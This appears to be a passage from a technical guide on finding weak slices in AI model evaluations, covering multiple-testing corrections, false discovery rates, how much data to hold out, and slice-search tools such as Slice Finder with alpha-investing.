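The family of tests to correct for includes every test that could have put a slice in the final report. If the split was clean, these are the tests the evaluator listed before opening the held-out half. An evaluator who searched 40 topics and carried ten forward corrects for ten, including any whose results are uninteresting. The other 30 were dropped using only the discovery half, so the held-out questions can't put them in the report.

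If the split was not clean, the family includes every slice the search could have chosen. Suppose the evaluator picked contract law as the lowest-scoring of 40 topics on all 4,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.015. Multiplying by 40 gives a corrected p-value of 0.6, which is no evidence of a weakness. León and Anderson counted 136 candidate subgroups in two clinical measurements, which would require a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0004. After a search by eye, the evaluator usually doesn't know how many slices to correct for.

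Each slice added to the list makes a real weakness harder to detect. The last column of this table assumes a true accuracy of 70% on one topic and 80% elsewhere, with 50 held-out questions on the topic.

| Slices tested | Chance of a false alarm without correction, if no gap is real | Bonferroni cutoff | Power with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 45% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.017 | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 15% |
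| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 0.00125 | 7% |

It is therefore better to test a short list of slices than a thorough one. But splitting the data isn't always worthwhile when the evaluator can list all the slices beforehand. Testing all 40 topics on their full 100 questions, with a Bonferroni correction for 40, would detect the weak topic about 19% of the time. Testing a list of ten on the held-out half would detect it 15% of the time, provided the discovery half put it on the list. The correction makes the p-values valid without a split, though the measured gaps for topics that reach significance will still be too large on average.

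The number of tests to correct for also depends on which comparisons are made. Comparing 40 topics with one another takes 780 tests, while comparing each with a single reference takes 40. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analyzing model performance by subgroup, avoids pairwise tests for this reason. It compares each subgroup once, with people who differ from it on every defining attribute, and applies Holm's correction.

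Each added metric or model multiplies the number of tests. Ten slices with four metrics make 40 tests, and a second model makes 80, with a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0006. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) measures accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC in each subgroup and applies a Bonferroni correction to the comparisons. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing framework for clinical risk models, runs fewer tests because it tests only one measure, named in advance, which is the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across comparisons specified beforehand, and reports AUC and calibration without testing them. Groups below a minimum size get a warning instead of a test, which also reduces the number of tests and is legitimate as long as the rule doesn't depend on the scores.

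Evaluators can disagree about which tests belong in the same family. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which compared 35 outcomes divided into three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing and reaction times. Critics objected that the researchers had corrected within each group rather than across all 35 outcomes.

| Correction at the 5% level | Three separate families | One joint family |
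|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate (Hochberg's procedure, similar to Holm's) | 6 discoveries | 2 discoveries |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 9 discoveries | 9 discoveries |

The false discovery rate was less sensitive here because it is a proportion, which doesn't necessarily grow when families merge. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that controlling it in each of several families also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and each includes some real effects. The second condition matters to an evaluator who audits 20 models separately. If none of the models has a real weakness, about one audit will produce a false alarm, and every discovery across the 20 audits will be false.

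A weakness of the false discovery rate is that obvious discoveries make it easier for doubtful ones to pass. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 slices on which everyone already knows the model fails, all with p-values near zero. The topic with a p-value of 0.041 moves from sixth place out of ten to 26th out of 30. Its cutoff rises from 0.030 to 0.043, so the procedure flags it although the evidence about it hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore list only slices whose status is in question.

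### Overlapping slices and dependent tests

Overlapping slices cause a similar problem, because one weakness can appear on the list many times. Suppose the model is weak on contract law, and the evaluator tests nine versions of that slice, such as long contract law questions and contract law questions about leases. If the procedure correctly flags all nine and mistakenly flags one unrelated slice, only 10% of the discoveries are false, but one of the two distinct findings is wrong. Testing several metrics can have the same effect. With three metrics, nine correct discoveries might concern only three slices, so one false discovery in a fourth slice would make a quarter of the flagged slices wrong. The evaluator can reduce this problem by testing only one version of each suspected weakness on the held-out half.

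Overlap also makes the tests dependent. If 50 of the 200 held-out law questions are about contract law, the scores for "contract law" and "law" have a correlation of √(50/200) = 0.5. The Bonferroni and Holm procedures remain valid under any dependence, though they become stricter than necessary when the results rise and fall together. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result only for independent tests.

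Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, when a slice with no real gap looks worse by chance, the other slices must not tend to look better. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if each slice with no real gap has a zero or positive correlation with every other slice.

Whether this condition holds depends on what each topic is compared with. Topics that share no questions give independent results if the evaluator compares each with a fixed target such as 75%. Comparing several topics with one common control topic produces positive correlations, because an unusually high control score makes them all look weak. Comparing each topic with all the others produces slightly negative correlations, because a low score in chemistry lowers the score that contract law is compared with. With 40 equally large topics, the correlation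 is −1/39, or about −0.03. The proof doesn't cover this case, but such a small correlation is unlikely to matter.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its nominal false discovery rate in two-sided tests of correlated normal statistics, although statisticians long believed it could not. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found after about 90 minutes of reasoning. In the example, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a shared random factor pushes the statistics for the true and false nulls in opposite directions. Some values of the factor make the real effects look larger, which loosens the cutoff, and also make the true nulls more likely to produce extreme values. At a nominal false discovery rate of 1%, the actual rate is above 1.04%.

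That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs worse cases. At a nominal 5%, the false discovery rate can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests, though the one-sided case requires negative correlations between true and false null hypotheses. Lei also proved that the ratio of the actual rate to the nominal rate can grow without limit as the nominal rate gets smaller. However, *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that the actual rate is at most of the order of q log(1/q) for a nominal rate q. This bound goes to zero with q, so an evaluator can still keep the actual rate below any desired level by setting q low enough.

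These examples were designed to break the procedure, and ordinary test slices are unlikely to resemble them. For a list of leads, the extra discoveries are worth the possible excess. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure's guarantee holds under any dependence, including distributions that its inventors call bizarre, but in the ten-topic example it flags only one topic. Holm's procedure flags two and gives a stronger guarantee, also under any dependence. Benjamini–Yekutieli becomes more useful when the list is long and many of the gaps are real.

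### Flagging groups with Benjamini–Hochberg

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, turn the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure into a method for auditing a model across many groups. The evaluator chooses a performance measure on which higher is worse, such as the error rate, a target and a tolerance. The null hypothesis for each group is that its mean exceeds the target by no more than the tolerance. The method then has five steps:

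1. Measure each group's gap from the target.
2. Resample the whole dataset with replacement many times (500 in their experiments), and measure every gap again in each resample.
3. For each group, take the median absolute change from the original gap and divide it by 0.674, the median absolute value of a standard normal variable. The result is the standard error.
4. Subtract the tolerance from the measured gap, divide by the standard error, and convert the result to a one-sided p-value.
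5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values and flag the groups it selects.

They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the target is known in advance and either the groups don't overlap or the scores are all 0 or 1. The groups must also not be vanishingly small, and scores must vary within each group. The tests are independent when the groups don't overlap. When all scores are 0 or 1, any amount of overlap is allowed because overlapping groups are always positively dependent.

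A short calculation shows why. Suppose groups A and B have true mean scores a and b, and the mean among items in both groups is c. The covariance between the two measured means has the same sign as the average of (score − a)(score − b) over the shared items. A share c of those items have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is

c(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − c)ab,

which can't be negative. With other kinds of scores it can be. If every shared item had a loss of 0.5, while A averaged 0.3 and B averaged 0.7, the result would be 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04.

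Cherian and Candès expect the method to work beyond these conditions, including when the evaluator estimates the target from the same data. They checked this on Folktables, a dataset of US census survey data. They trained models on 1,000 records from California to predict people's incomes, and audited them on samples of 100 to 3,200 other records, with a false discovery rate of 10%. One audit compared each group's error rate with a fixed target of 50%, which meets the conditions. For the other two, they had to estimate the target, which was the population's average error rate in one and its average squared error in the other.

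Over 1,000 trials, the actual false discovery rate was far below 10% in every setting. With 100 records, it was 4.5% for the fixed target, 0.3% for the average error rate and zero for the squared error. These low rates are weaker support for the method than they seem. Cherian and Candès explain that most of the groups that shouldn't have been flagged were well below the threshold, where false flags are rare anyway. A method that never flagged anything would also have a false discovery rate of zero. Groups exactly at the threshold would be a harder test.

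They also audited COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, on 6,781 defendants. The groups, 48 by one count in the paper and 58 by another, were all the combinations of race, sex and age band, including broader groups such as all women. The audit looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, it flagged nearly every group under 25. Among African-American defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the younger groups, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

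A second audit used the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, which the makers of COMPAS consider a fairer measure. It flagged three groups for which this share was more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single weakness. The audit doesn't establish which of the three groups best describes it.

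The method requires a finite list of groups. When there are too many possible groups to list, such as all ranges of several numerical features, Cherian and Candès advise splitting the data first. The evaluator grows a regression tree on one part and tests its leaves on the other. The leaves never overlap, so this also meets the first condition for any kind of score.

### Leads and public claims

The five topics flagged by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure are more useful to engineers than the two flagged by Holm's when they want a list of leads and a false discovery does little harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that the accepted false discovery rate may be higher than the usual 5% in this kind of screening. At 10%, the procedure would also flag the sixth topic.

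A public statement about one topic needs the family-wise rate both because a mistake does more harm and because the false discovery rate is an average over the list, whose weaker entries are less reliable than its stronger ones. In the ten-topic example, the estimated share of false alarms among all five flagged topics was 4.8%. The same calculation gives 10 × 0.0052 = 0.052 expected false alarms for the first two topics, or 2.6% of them. For the other three it gives 10 × (0.024 − 0.0052) = 0.188, or 6.3%. The 5% limit applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't cover a published claim about only the fifth topic.

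Someone who reads a list of 20 flagged groups will probably write about the most newsworthy one. If a procedure controls the family-wise error rate at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every flag is correct, so the guarantee covers any selection from the list. Controlling the false discovery rate gives no such protection for part of a list. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) tried to extend the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee to other selections, but the constructions it tried gave nothing useful unless the procedure had rejected every hypothesis.

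This is a reason to disagree with one of Benjamini and Hochberg's examples. Researchers compared two treatments on 15 outcomes in a trial of 421 heart attack patients, and reported lower mortality with one treatment based on a p-value of 0.0095. Mortality fails the Bonferroni test, which has a cutoff of 0.0033. But its p-value is the fourth-smallest of the 15, for which the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 0.013, so Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the mortality claim has adequate support. Their procedure supports the broader claim that the treatment has several advantages, most of which are probably real, but a doctor who cares only about survival needs evidence for that single outcome.

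Which error rate to control when choosing between models depends on the decision. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the false discovery rate when people make a separate choice for each subgroup. A company does this when it sends each topic to whichever of two models handles it better, and a few wrong choices do limited harm. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the family-wise error rate important when someone picks a single winner from the treatments that beat the standard one, because the whole decision is wrong if that one finding is false. The same applies when a company replaces its current model with one of several candidates.

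Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate for flags because they consider a false accusation of bad performance less harmful than a false assurance of good performance. For assurances they use a stricter standard, bounds that hold for all groups at once. Their ranking of the harms is reasonable when a flag leads to an internal investigation, but less convincing when a group is flagged in a court case or a newspaper.

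Strict correction can also keep real weaknesses hidden from the public. With ten slices of 50 questions each, Bonferroni misses a 10-point weakness 85% of the time, so an evaluator who publishes only what passes will leave most such weaknesses unreported. To avoid false alarms without missing so many real weaknesses, the evaluator can choose one topic from the Benjamini–Hochberg list, write fresh questions on it and run a single test. That test needs no correction because it is the only one in its family, and about 130 questions would give it 80% power against a 10-point weakness.

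## How much data to hold out

An evaluator can use each test question to find a weak slice or to measure it, but not both. Splitting the data therefore reduces statistical power. How much depends on the number of slices the evaluator searches, the number they then test on the held-out questions, and the share of questions they use for each step.

### The price in power

Let d be a slice's true gap divided by its standard error on the full data. The evaluator searches m slices, carries k of them forward and uses a share f of the data for discovery. Write z(p) for the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability p. An evaluator who runs one-sided tests of all m slices on all the data, with a Bonferroni correction, detects the weak slice with probability

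Φ(d − z(α/m)).

After a split, the test has only a share 1 − f of the data, so the gap shrinks to d√(1 − f) standard errors, but the correction is for k slices instead of m. The power is

(chance that the search selects the slice) × Φ(d√(1 − f) − z(α/k)).

This example assumes α = 0.05 and a weak topic with a gap of d = 4 standard errors. With 100 questions per topic and a standard error of 4 points, that topic is about 16 points weaker than the rest. If the evaluator tests all 40 topics on all the data, the cutoff is 3.02 standard errors and the power is Φ(0.98) = 84%. With an even split, the gap is 2.83 standard errors in each half. The weak topic is among the five worst in the discovery half 94% of the time. If the evaluator tests only those five on the held-out half, the cutoff is 2.33 and the weak topic passes it with probability Φ(0.50) = 69%. The overall power with the split is therefore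 0.94 × 0.69 = 65%.

| Slices searched | Power on all the data | Chance that an even split selects the slice | Power with an even split | Best discovery share | Power at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 94% | 65% | about 35% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 59% | 41% | about 55% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 32% | 22% | about 60% | 24% |

Splitting has less power than Bonferroni on the full data in every row, even at the best share, because the Bonferroni cutoff rises slowly. Searching 250 times as many slices raises it only from 3.02 to 4.42 standard errors. Carrying forward only the worst topic doesn't help much. It removes the need for a correction, but the search then misses the weak topic more often, and with 40 topics and an even split the power is 64%. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in theory,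 showing that as the number of tests grows, the smallest effect that a split followed by Bonferroni can reliably detect is no smaller than for Bonferroni on the full data.

So an evaluator who has a fixed list of slices and accurate p-values should test the whole list on all the data.

### When a split is worth the price

The full-data test needs a value for m. There usually isn't one after a search by eye, so testing on held-out data after a split may be the only valid option. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, lists room for free exploration and human judgment as an advantage of splitting.

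A long list also requires p-values that are accurate far out in the tail. Suppose there are 10,000 slices of 100 answers each, and in every slice the model cites only real sources in 98% of answers. A test that uses a normal approximation with the correct standard error flags a slice when its failure rate is at least 4.42 standard errors above 2%, which takes nine or more failures. The nominal chance of this is 1 in 200,000, but the exact binomial probability is about 1 in 5,300, so the evaluator would expect about two false discoveries instead of 0.05. With five slices of 50 held-out answers each, the cutoff is four failures, and the true probability is 1.8% instead of the nominal 1%, which is off by a factor of about 2 rather than 38. An exact test solves the problem for right-or-wrong scores, but there may be no exact test for skewed losses.

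Splitting can also have more power than a Bonferroni correction when most slices on the list have no chance of passing the test. Small finds that Bonferroni has more power than splitting in randomized trials and less in observational studies. In an observational study, a cautious test allows for hidden differences between treated and untreated people, so outcomes that the treatment doesn't affect have p-values far above the cutoff. Splitting screens out these outcomes before the final test, whereas a Bonferroni correction still counts them.

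A tolerance has the same effect in a model evaluation. Suppose the evaluator tests whether any of 40 topics is more than 5 points weaker than the rest, and each topic has enough questions for a standard error of 0.5 points. One topic is 7 points weaker and the others have no gap. The weak topic's gap exceeds the tolerance by four standard errors, so Bonferroni on the full data again has 84% power. But using a tenth of the data to pick the weakest topic finds the right one 98% of the time, and a single test on the other nine-tenths then succeeds 98% of the time, so splitting the data has 96% power overall.

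Published simulations show smaller gains. With an allowance for hidden bias, *Planning for gold* (Bekerman, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reports power of 65% for a well-designed split, 58% for Bonferroni on all the data, and 28% for a naive split. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) simulated 1,000 outcomes, of which the treatment affected 100. With 200 matched pairs and no allowance for hidden bias, Bonferroni detected 35% of the affected outcomes and the split detected 31%. With the largest allowance, the split detected 2.6% and Bonferroni 1.7%.

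### Choosing the share

The exact share matters little within a fairly wide range. In the example with 40 topics, any discovery share from 25% to 45% keeps the power within three points of the best. Yin and Small found a similar pattern: with 200 pairs and no hidden bias, testing on anything from 58% to 76% of the data gave at least 95% of the maximum power. They recommend testing on about 60% when controlling the family-wise error rate. One passage in their paper calls this 60% the planning share, but their algorithm uses it for the tests. Small uses a third of the data for planning, and Bekerman and colleagues use a fifth.

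Using a third of the data for discovery is a reasonable default when the search covers a few dozen slices. A search through thousands of feature combinations needs half or more, because more slices will look weak by chance, which makes the truly weak slice harder to identify. An evaluator who mainly wants a precise number to publish should hold out more data for estimation.

Yin and Small recommend testing on about 90% of the data when controlling the false discovery rate. In the simulation above, this found 53% of the affected outcomes, compared with 35% for Bonferroni. However, they didn't run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the full data, so the gain may come from the looser error rate rather than the split.

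The choice of which slices to carry forward also matters. Bekerman and colleagues select the outcomes that look able to pass the test in the second sample. An evaluator can do the same by shrinking each discovery gap, dividing it by the standard error expected on the held-out items, and dropping slices that would probably fail. This calculation uses only discovery data, so it doesn't affect the validity of the tests.

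### Rare slices and minimum sizes

A random split can leave very few questions from a rare subgroup in the held-out half. If six questions carry the tag "maritime contracts", there is an 11% chance that at most one of them lands there. Stratifying the split by tag guarantees that three do. When there are too many tags for this, the evaluator can sort the questions by their main features, pair neighbors, and randomly assign one question from each pair to each half.

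The evaluator must stratify the split by features, never by scores. If each half received the same number of wrong answers on every topic, a topic that scored badly by chance in the discovery half would score just as badly in the held-out half.

Stratification can't make a small slice informative, though. With 50 held-out questions and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval extends about 11 points each way. The table gives the accuracy gap that a one-sided test detects with 80% power when the model's accuracy elsewhere is 80%.

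| Held-out questions in the slice | One slice tested | Five slices tested, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 points | 32 points |
| 50 | 17 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 6 points |

The evaluator should base the minimum slice size on the smallest accuracy gap that matters. For a gap of 10 points, the minimum is about 130 held-out questions per slice for one test and 210 for five tests. A topic with 50 is large enough to test only if the evaluator is satisfied with detecting a very large drop in accuracy. The report can still include slices below the minimum, with their intervals. The evaluator should set the minimum before searching and express it in expected held-out items. If a third of the data goes to discovery, a slice with 25 items there will have about 50 in the held-out part.

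### When honest forests predict better

Honest estimation also makes predictions less accurate, as Athey and Imbens's simulation showed for single trees. Hou and Fernández-Loría measured how this loss depends on signal strength. Their benchmark combines real records from a program for infants with simulated outcomes, so the true treatment effect is known for every record. Each dataset has 4,802 records and 58 features. They assigned the treatment at random and trained an honest and an adaptive forest on 4,000 records, tuning the minimum leaf size of each separately. They then tested the predictions on the other 802 records. They excluded 496 of the 7,500 datasets, in which neither forest found significant variation in effects.

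Each forest's score is the share of the true variation in effects that its predictions captured. The table compares three strategies against always picking the better forest in hindsight.

| Strategy | Average loss, in percentage points | How often it used the worse forest | Average loss when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adaptive | 1.36 | 25% | 5.42 |
| Always honest | 3.44 | 75% | 4.60 |
| Choose by cross-validation | 1.24 | 31% | 4.05 |

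In the tenth of datasets with the weakest signal, honest forests matched adaptive ones with about 7% less data. As the signal grew stronger, honest forests came to need more data than adaptive ones, up to the 27% mentioned earlier. But the adaptive forests' worst failures were more serious. The cross-validation rule limits these failures by using the honest forest unless the adaptive forest's error is at least one standard error lower.

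The comparison probably makes adaptive forests look slightly better than they are, because most of the excluded datasets had weak signals. Hou and Fernández-Loría accept that honest estimation may be better for tests and confidence intervals, and suggest using a separate forest for each purpose. For example, a company could use an adaptive forest to choose which model answers each question, and still publish gaps measured on held-out questions.

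There may be no reason to hold out data if the only goal is to choose the best option. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments in which a manager adopts the treatment with the best result. Using all the data to pick the winner led to the best choices. Cross-fitting, which rotates parts of the data between selection and measurement, gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true value when the treatments were equal or moderately different. The uncorrected average was the least biased when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations. By the same logic, a team deciding which topic to work on first should use every question to rank the topics.

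### Splits that adapt to the data

The evaluator doesn't have to fix the held-out share in advance. They can look at the scores on a fifth of the questions, list the weak topics, and look at more scores only if the list is still changing. When they stop, the remaining questions become the held-out part. The scores on those questions didn't influence the decision to stop, so the held-out measurements are still unbiased.

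Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, developed a more elaborate version called AdaSplit for clinical trials with subgroups fixed in advance. Their test compares the observed result with the results of many imaginary trials that reassign the treatment by coin flip. A model that predicts each person's treatment effect makes the test more powerful, but the model can't learn from the treatment assignments that the test uses. It can, however, use everyone's features and outcomes. AdaSplit therefore hides only the assignments, and chooses which ones to reveal:

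1. Reveal the assignments of a random 5% of each subgroup and fit the model.
2. For everyone else, estimate the probability that they received the treatment, given their features and outcome.
3. Reveal one more person's assignment, starting with people whom the treatment seems to harm and continuing with those whose probability is closest to 50%.
4. Refit the model and repeat until its predictions stop changing or about half of each subgroup is revealed.
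5. Move any remaining people with negative predicted effects to the model's share, up to the same limit, and test the treatment on the rest.

People with probabilities near 0 or 100% stay in the test because the model can already predict their assignments, so revealing them would add little. The order never depends on a hidden assignment, so if the treatment does nothing, the hidden assignments are still fair coin flips and the p-values are valid.

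In simulated trials with 500 people in five subgroups, AdaSplit detected 96% of the subgroup effects with Holm's correction at the 20% level. A random half-and-half split detected 55%, and a test that used all the data without a model detected 27%. The simulated treatment effect and the fitted model were both linear, so the gains may be smaller on real data. Among 8,746 participants in a blood pressure trial, AdaSplit found significant effects in two of eight subgroups, and the other methods found none.

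The method tests whether the treatment affects anyone in the subgroup. It doesn't give an honest estimate of the average effect, because the people it keeps for the test tend to benefit more than the rest. It also needs randomly assigned labels, which a single model's scores don't have. It could perhaps compare two models if we hid which score belongs to which model on each question.

### Why the next split can give a different answer

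A held-out result depends on which questions land in the held-out half. Suppose the model answered 70 of the 100 contract law questions correctly and the evaluator tests the topic on a random 50. The held-out score then varies from split to split with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The p-value is 0.02 if the held-out half contains 33 correct answers and 0.16 if it contains 37. About 41% of splits would produce a significant result.

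The same happens with real data. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) reports that 50 random splits of one dataset gave very different p-values for the same variable. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2023) reanalyzes a study of 390 parliamentary candidates in Sierra Leone that used cross-validation to choose among 48 characteristics. Across random splits, the two most common results were a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, each occurring more than 20% of the time.

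### Using both halves for both jobs

In cross-fitting, the evaluator searches half A and measures on half B, then searches B and measures on A. Small calls this cross-screening when it is used for tests. If each direction uses half the significance level, the total risk of a false discovery stays within that level. In the example with d = 4 and 40 topics, cross-screening raises the power of an even split from 65% to 77%, still below the 84% from testing everything on all the data. Small recommends it for small samples, where a single planning sample may not be enough to make sensible plans. The two searches must not influence each other, so they need to be run by a program or by two people who don't share their findings.

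A cross-fitted score averages the two measurements. It is an unbiased estimate of the model's average performance on the slices that this kind of search picks, but it can mislead about one particular slice. If both searches pick contract law, the cross-fitted score is the full-data score of 70%, including its selection bias. With 40 equally good topics, the same topic scores lowest in both halves once in 40 evaluations. It then averages 67.8% in each half, so the cross-fitted score is 12 points too low.

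Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves that averages over repeated cross-fitting are approximately normal in large samples if the fitted model converges to a limit, however slowly. A search for the weakest topic has no such limit when several topics tie for last place, because the choice among them stays random no matter how much data there is. Fava also shows that the ordinary confidence interval for the difference between a new model and a baseline can be too narrow if they perform about equally well. He proposes first testing whether the new model beats the baseline on any split, allowing for the overlap between splits, and then extending the interval to include zero if the test finds no improvement.

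### Combining p-values from many splits

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, propose avoiding the p-value lottery by repeating the split many times. For test slices, their method works like this:

1. In each split, search the discovery half and test the selected slices on the other half.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of slices selected in that split, and give every other slice a p-value of 1.
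3. For each slice, take the median of its p-values over all splits and double it.

The doubling is valid because, if a slice has no real gap, on average at most a fraction α/2 of splits give it a p-value of α/2 or less. The chance that at least half of the splits do so is therefore at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α.

The median rule can't flag a slice that the search selects in fewer than half of the splits. If only the lowest-scoring topic is tested, the rule would miss many real weaknesses, since a topic 10 points below the others comes lowest in only 38% of discovery halves. The evaluator can instead use a lower quantile of the p-values, such as the 10th percentile multiplied by 10. If the evaluator chooses the best quantile after seeing the p-values, the result must also be multiplied by about 4.

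Meinshausen and colleagues found in simulations that combining splits increased power and reduced false selections. But combination rules that are valid under any dependence between the splits can be very conservative. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, show that comparing an average z-statistic with the usual cutoff can double a test's type I error rate, and that doubling the cutoff is a safe correction. For one slice named in advance with d = 4, a single even split has 88% power. Averaging over many splits and doubling the cutoff lowers power to 26%, while averaging with a correct cutoff would give 99%, the same as a test on all the data.

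Guo and Shah estimate the correct cutoff from the data. They repeat the whole procedure on many smaller subsamples to learn how the statistics from different splits depend on each other. They then replace each statistic with a value based on its rank, so that it has the distribution it would have if there were no gap. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, take medians of both confidence intervals and p-values and adjust their levels. Fava considers this approach conservative for most data.

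Ritzwoller and Romano address how many splits are enough. Their rule keeps adding splits until the estimated variance of the average falls below

½ × (ξ / z(β/2))²,

where ξ is the largest acceptable difference between two people who run the procedure on the same data, and β is the chance of exceeding it. If single-split scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, as for contract law, keeping the difference within 1 point 95% of the time takes about 160 splits. This makes the answer reproducible, but the uncertainty from having only 100 contract law questions remains.

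Combining p-values also requires the same slice in every split. This works for topics but not directly for decision trees, which may cut at age 37 in one split and 42 in the next.

### Confirming a slice with new questions

Writing new questions avoids the trade-off between search and measurement, because the evaluator can search all the existing data. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% on one topic and 80% on the other 39. With all 4,000 existing questions, the weak topic has the lowest score 61% of the time. The evaluator then writes 130 new questions on the lowest-scoring topic and runs one test, which has 80% power. The overall chance of finding and confirming the weakness is 49%, compared with 19% for testing all 40 topics on the existing data and 17% for choosing one topic on half the data and testing it on the other half. An even split would need 10,400 questions in total to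 hold out 130 on every topic.

The new questions have to represent the topic. Someone who imitates the questions the model got wrong will produce a harder slice than the one the evaluator found. It is better to give the writer the topic description without the model's answers.

New questions may also be harder than the old ones for reasons unrelated to the topic, and comparing them with the old 80% would then create or exaggerate a gap. To guard against this, the evaluator can have the same people write new questions on other topics, mix the two sets, and grade them together. The comparison group adds its own sampling error, so detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power takes about 230 questions in each group.

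## Search tools that test slices on the data they searched

Evaluators need software to search thousands of feature combinations for weak slices. Several tools test the slices they find on the same items they searched, so they need protection against selection bias other than splitting the data. Slice Finder, built by Chung and colleagues, was an early tool that combined a slice search with t-tests and a correction for multiple testing.

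### How Slice Finder searches

A slice in Slice Finder is a combination of feature values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". The tool first divides numerical features into ranges. It then treats the possible slices as a lattice, with each slice above the narrower slices that add one feature value to it. Suppose the 4,000 test questions have a topic (40 values), a format (4 values) and a length band (5 values). The first level then has 49 slices, the second 380 and the third 800.

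The search works down the lattice one level at a time:

1. Calculate the effect size of every slice on the level, and keep as candidates those that reach a threshold T.
2. Sort the candidates by size, largest first. If two have the same size, the one with the larger effect size comes first.
3. Test the candidates in that order with Welch's t-test, and report the significant ones.
4. Add one more feature value to every slice that failed step 1 or step 3, leave out any combination that lies inside a slice already reported, and repeat.
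5. Stop after reporting k slices or when no slices remain.

This order favors slices that are easy to describe and large enough to matter. On the census data, with T = 0.4, the first slices in the list were people married to a civilian spouse (14,065 people, effect size 0.58) and husbands (12,463 people, 0.52). These are almost the same people. The tool leaves out narrower versions of a reported slice, but it doesn't detect overlap between slices defined by different features.

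Slice Finder can also grow a decision tree and treat its branches as slices. In the census data, one of the tree's top five slices contained only 7 people, with an effect size of 0.58. If losses vary about as much inside a slice as outside it, t is roughly the effect size times the square root of the number of items in the slice. For this slice, t is about 1.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.09, so it would not be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test. It is in the top five because Chung and colleagues assumed in most of their experiments that every slice was significant, and examined significance separately.

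### A budget for false discoveries

The number of slices Slice Finder will test isn't known in advance, because each level of the search depends on the results of the one before. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures require that number, so Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine developed in *Alpha-Investing* for tests run one after another.

The evaluator starts with a budget W, for example 0.05, and chooses a significance level a for each test before running it. If the test finds nothing, it costs a/(1 − a). If it makes a discovery, it costs nothing and adds a reward to the budget, usually 0.05. The budget can't go below zero, so the highest affordable level is W/(1 + W). (*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) prints W/(1 − W) at one point, but its investing rules use the correct formula.)

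The evaluator chooses how much of the budget to use on each test. Slice Finder uses the best-foot-forward policy, which puts the whole budget into every test. Chung and colleagues chose it because they expect the large slices, which are tested first, to include most of the real discoveries. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* proposes more cautious policies, including one that always keeps a fixed share of the budget and never tests above the 5% level. The table shows both policies on the same five tests, with the cautious one keeping half of its budget each time.

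| Test | p-value | Level, spending everything | Result | Budget left | Level, keeping half | Result | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.048 | discovery | 0.100 | 0.024 | discovery | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.091 | discovery | 0.150 | 0.048 | discovery | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.130 | discovery | 0.200 | 0.050 | none | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.167 | none | 0 | 0.046 | none | 0.049 |
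| 5 | 0.0001 | 0 | no test possible | 0 | 0.024 | discovery | 0.099 |

The slices that best-foot-forward reports depend on the order of the tests as well as the p-values. It accepts the third slice, with a p-value of 0.10, because two earlier discoveries raised the budget. It then loses its whole budget on the fourth test and can't report the fifth slice, which has the strongest evidence.

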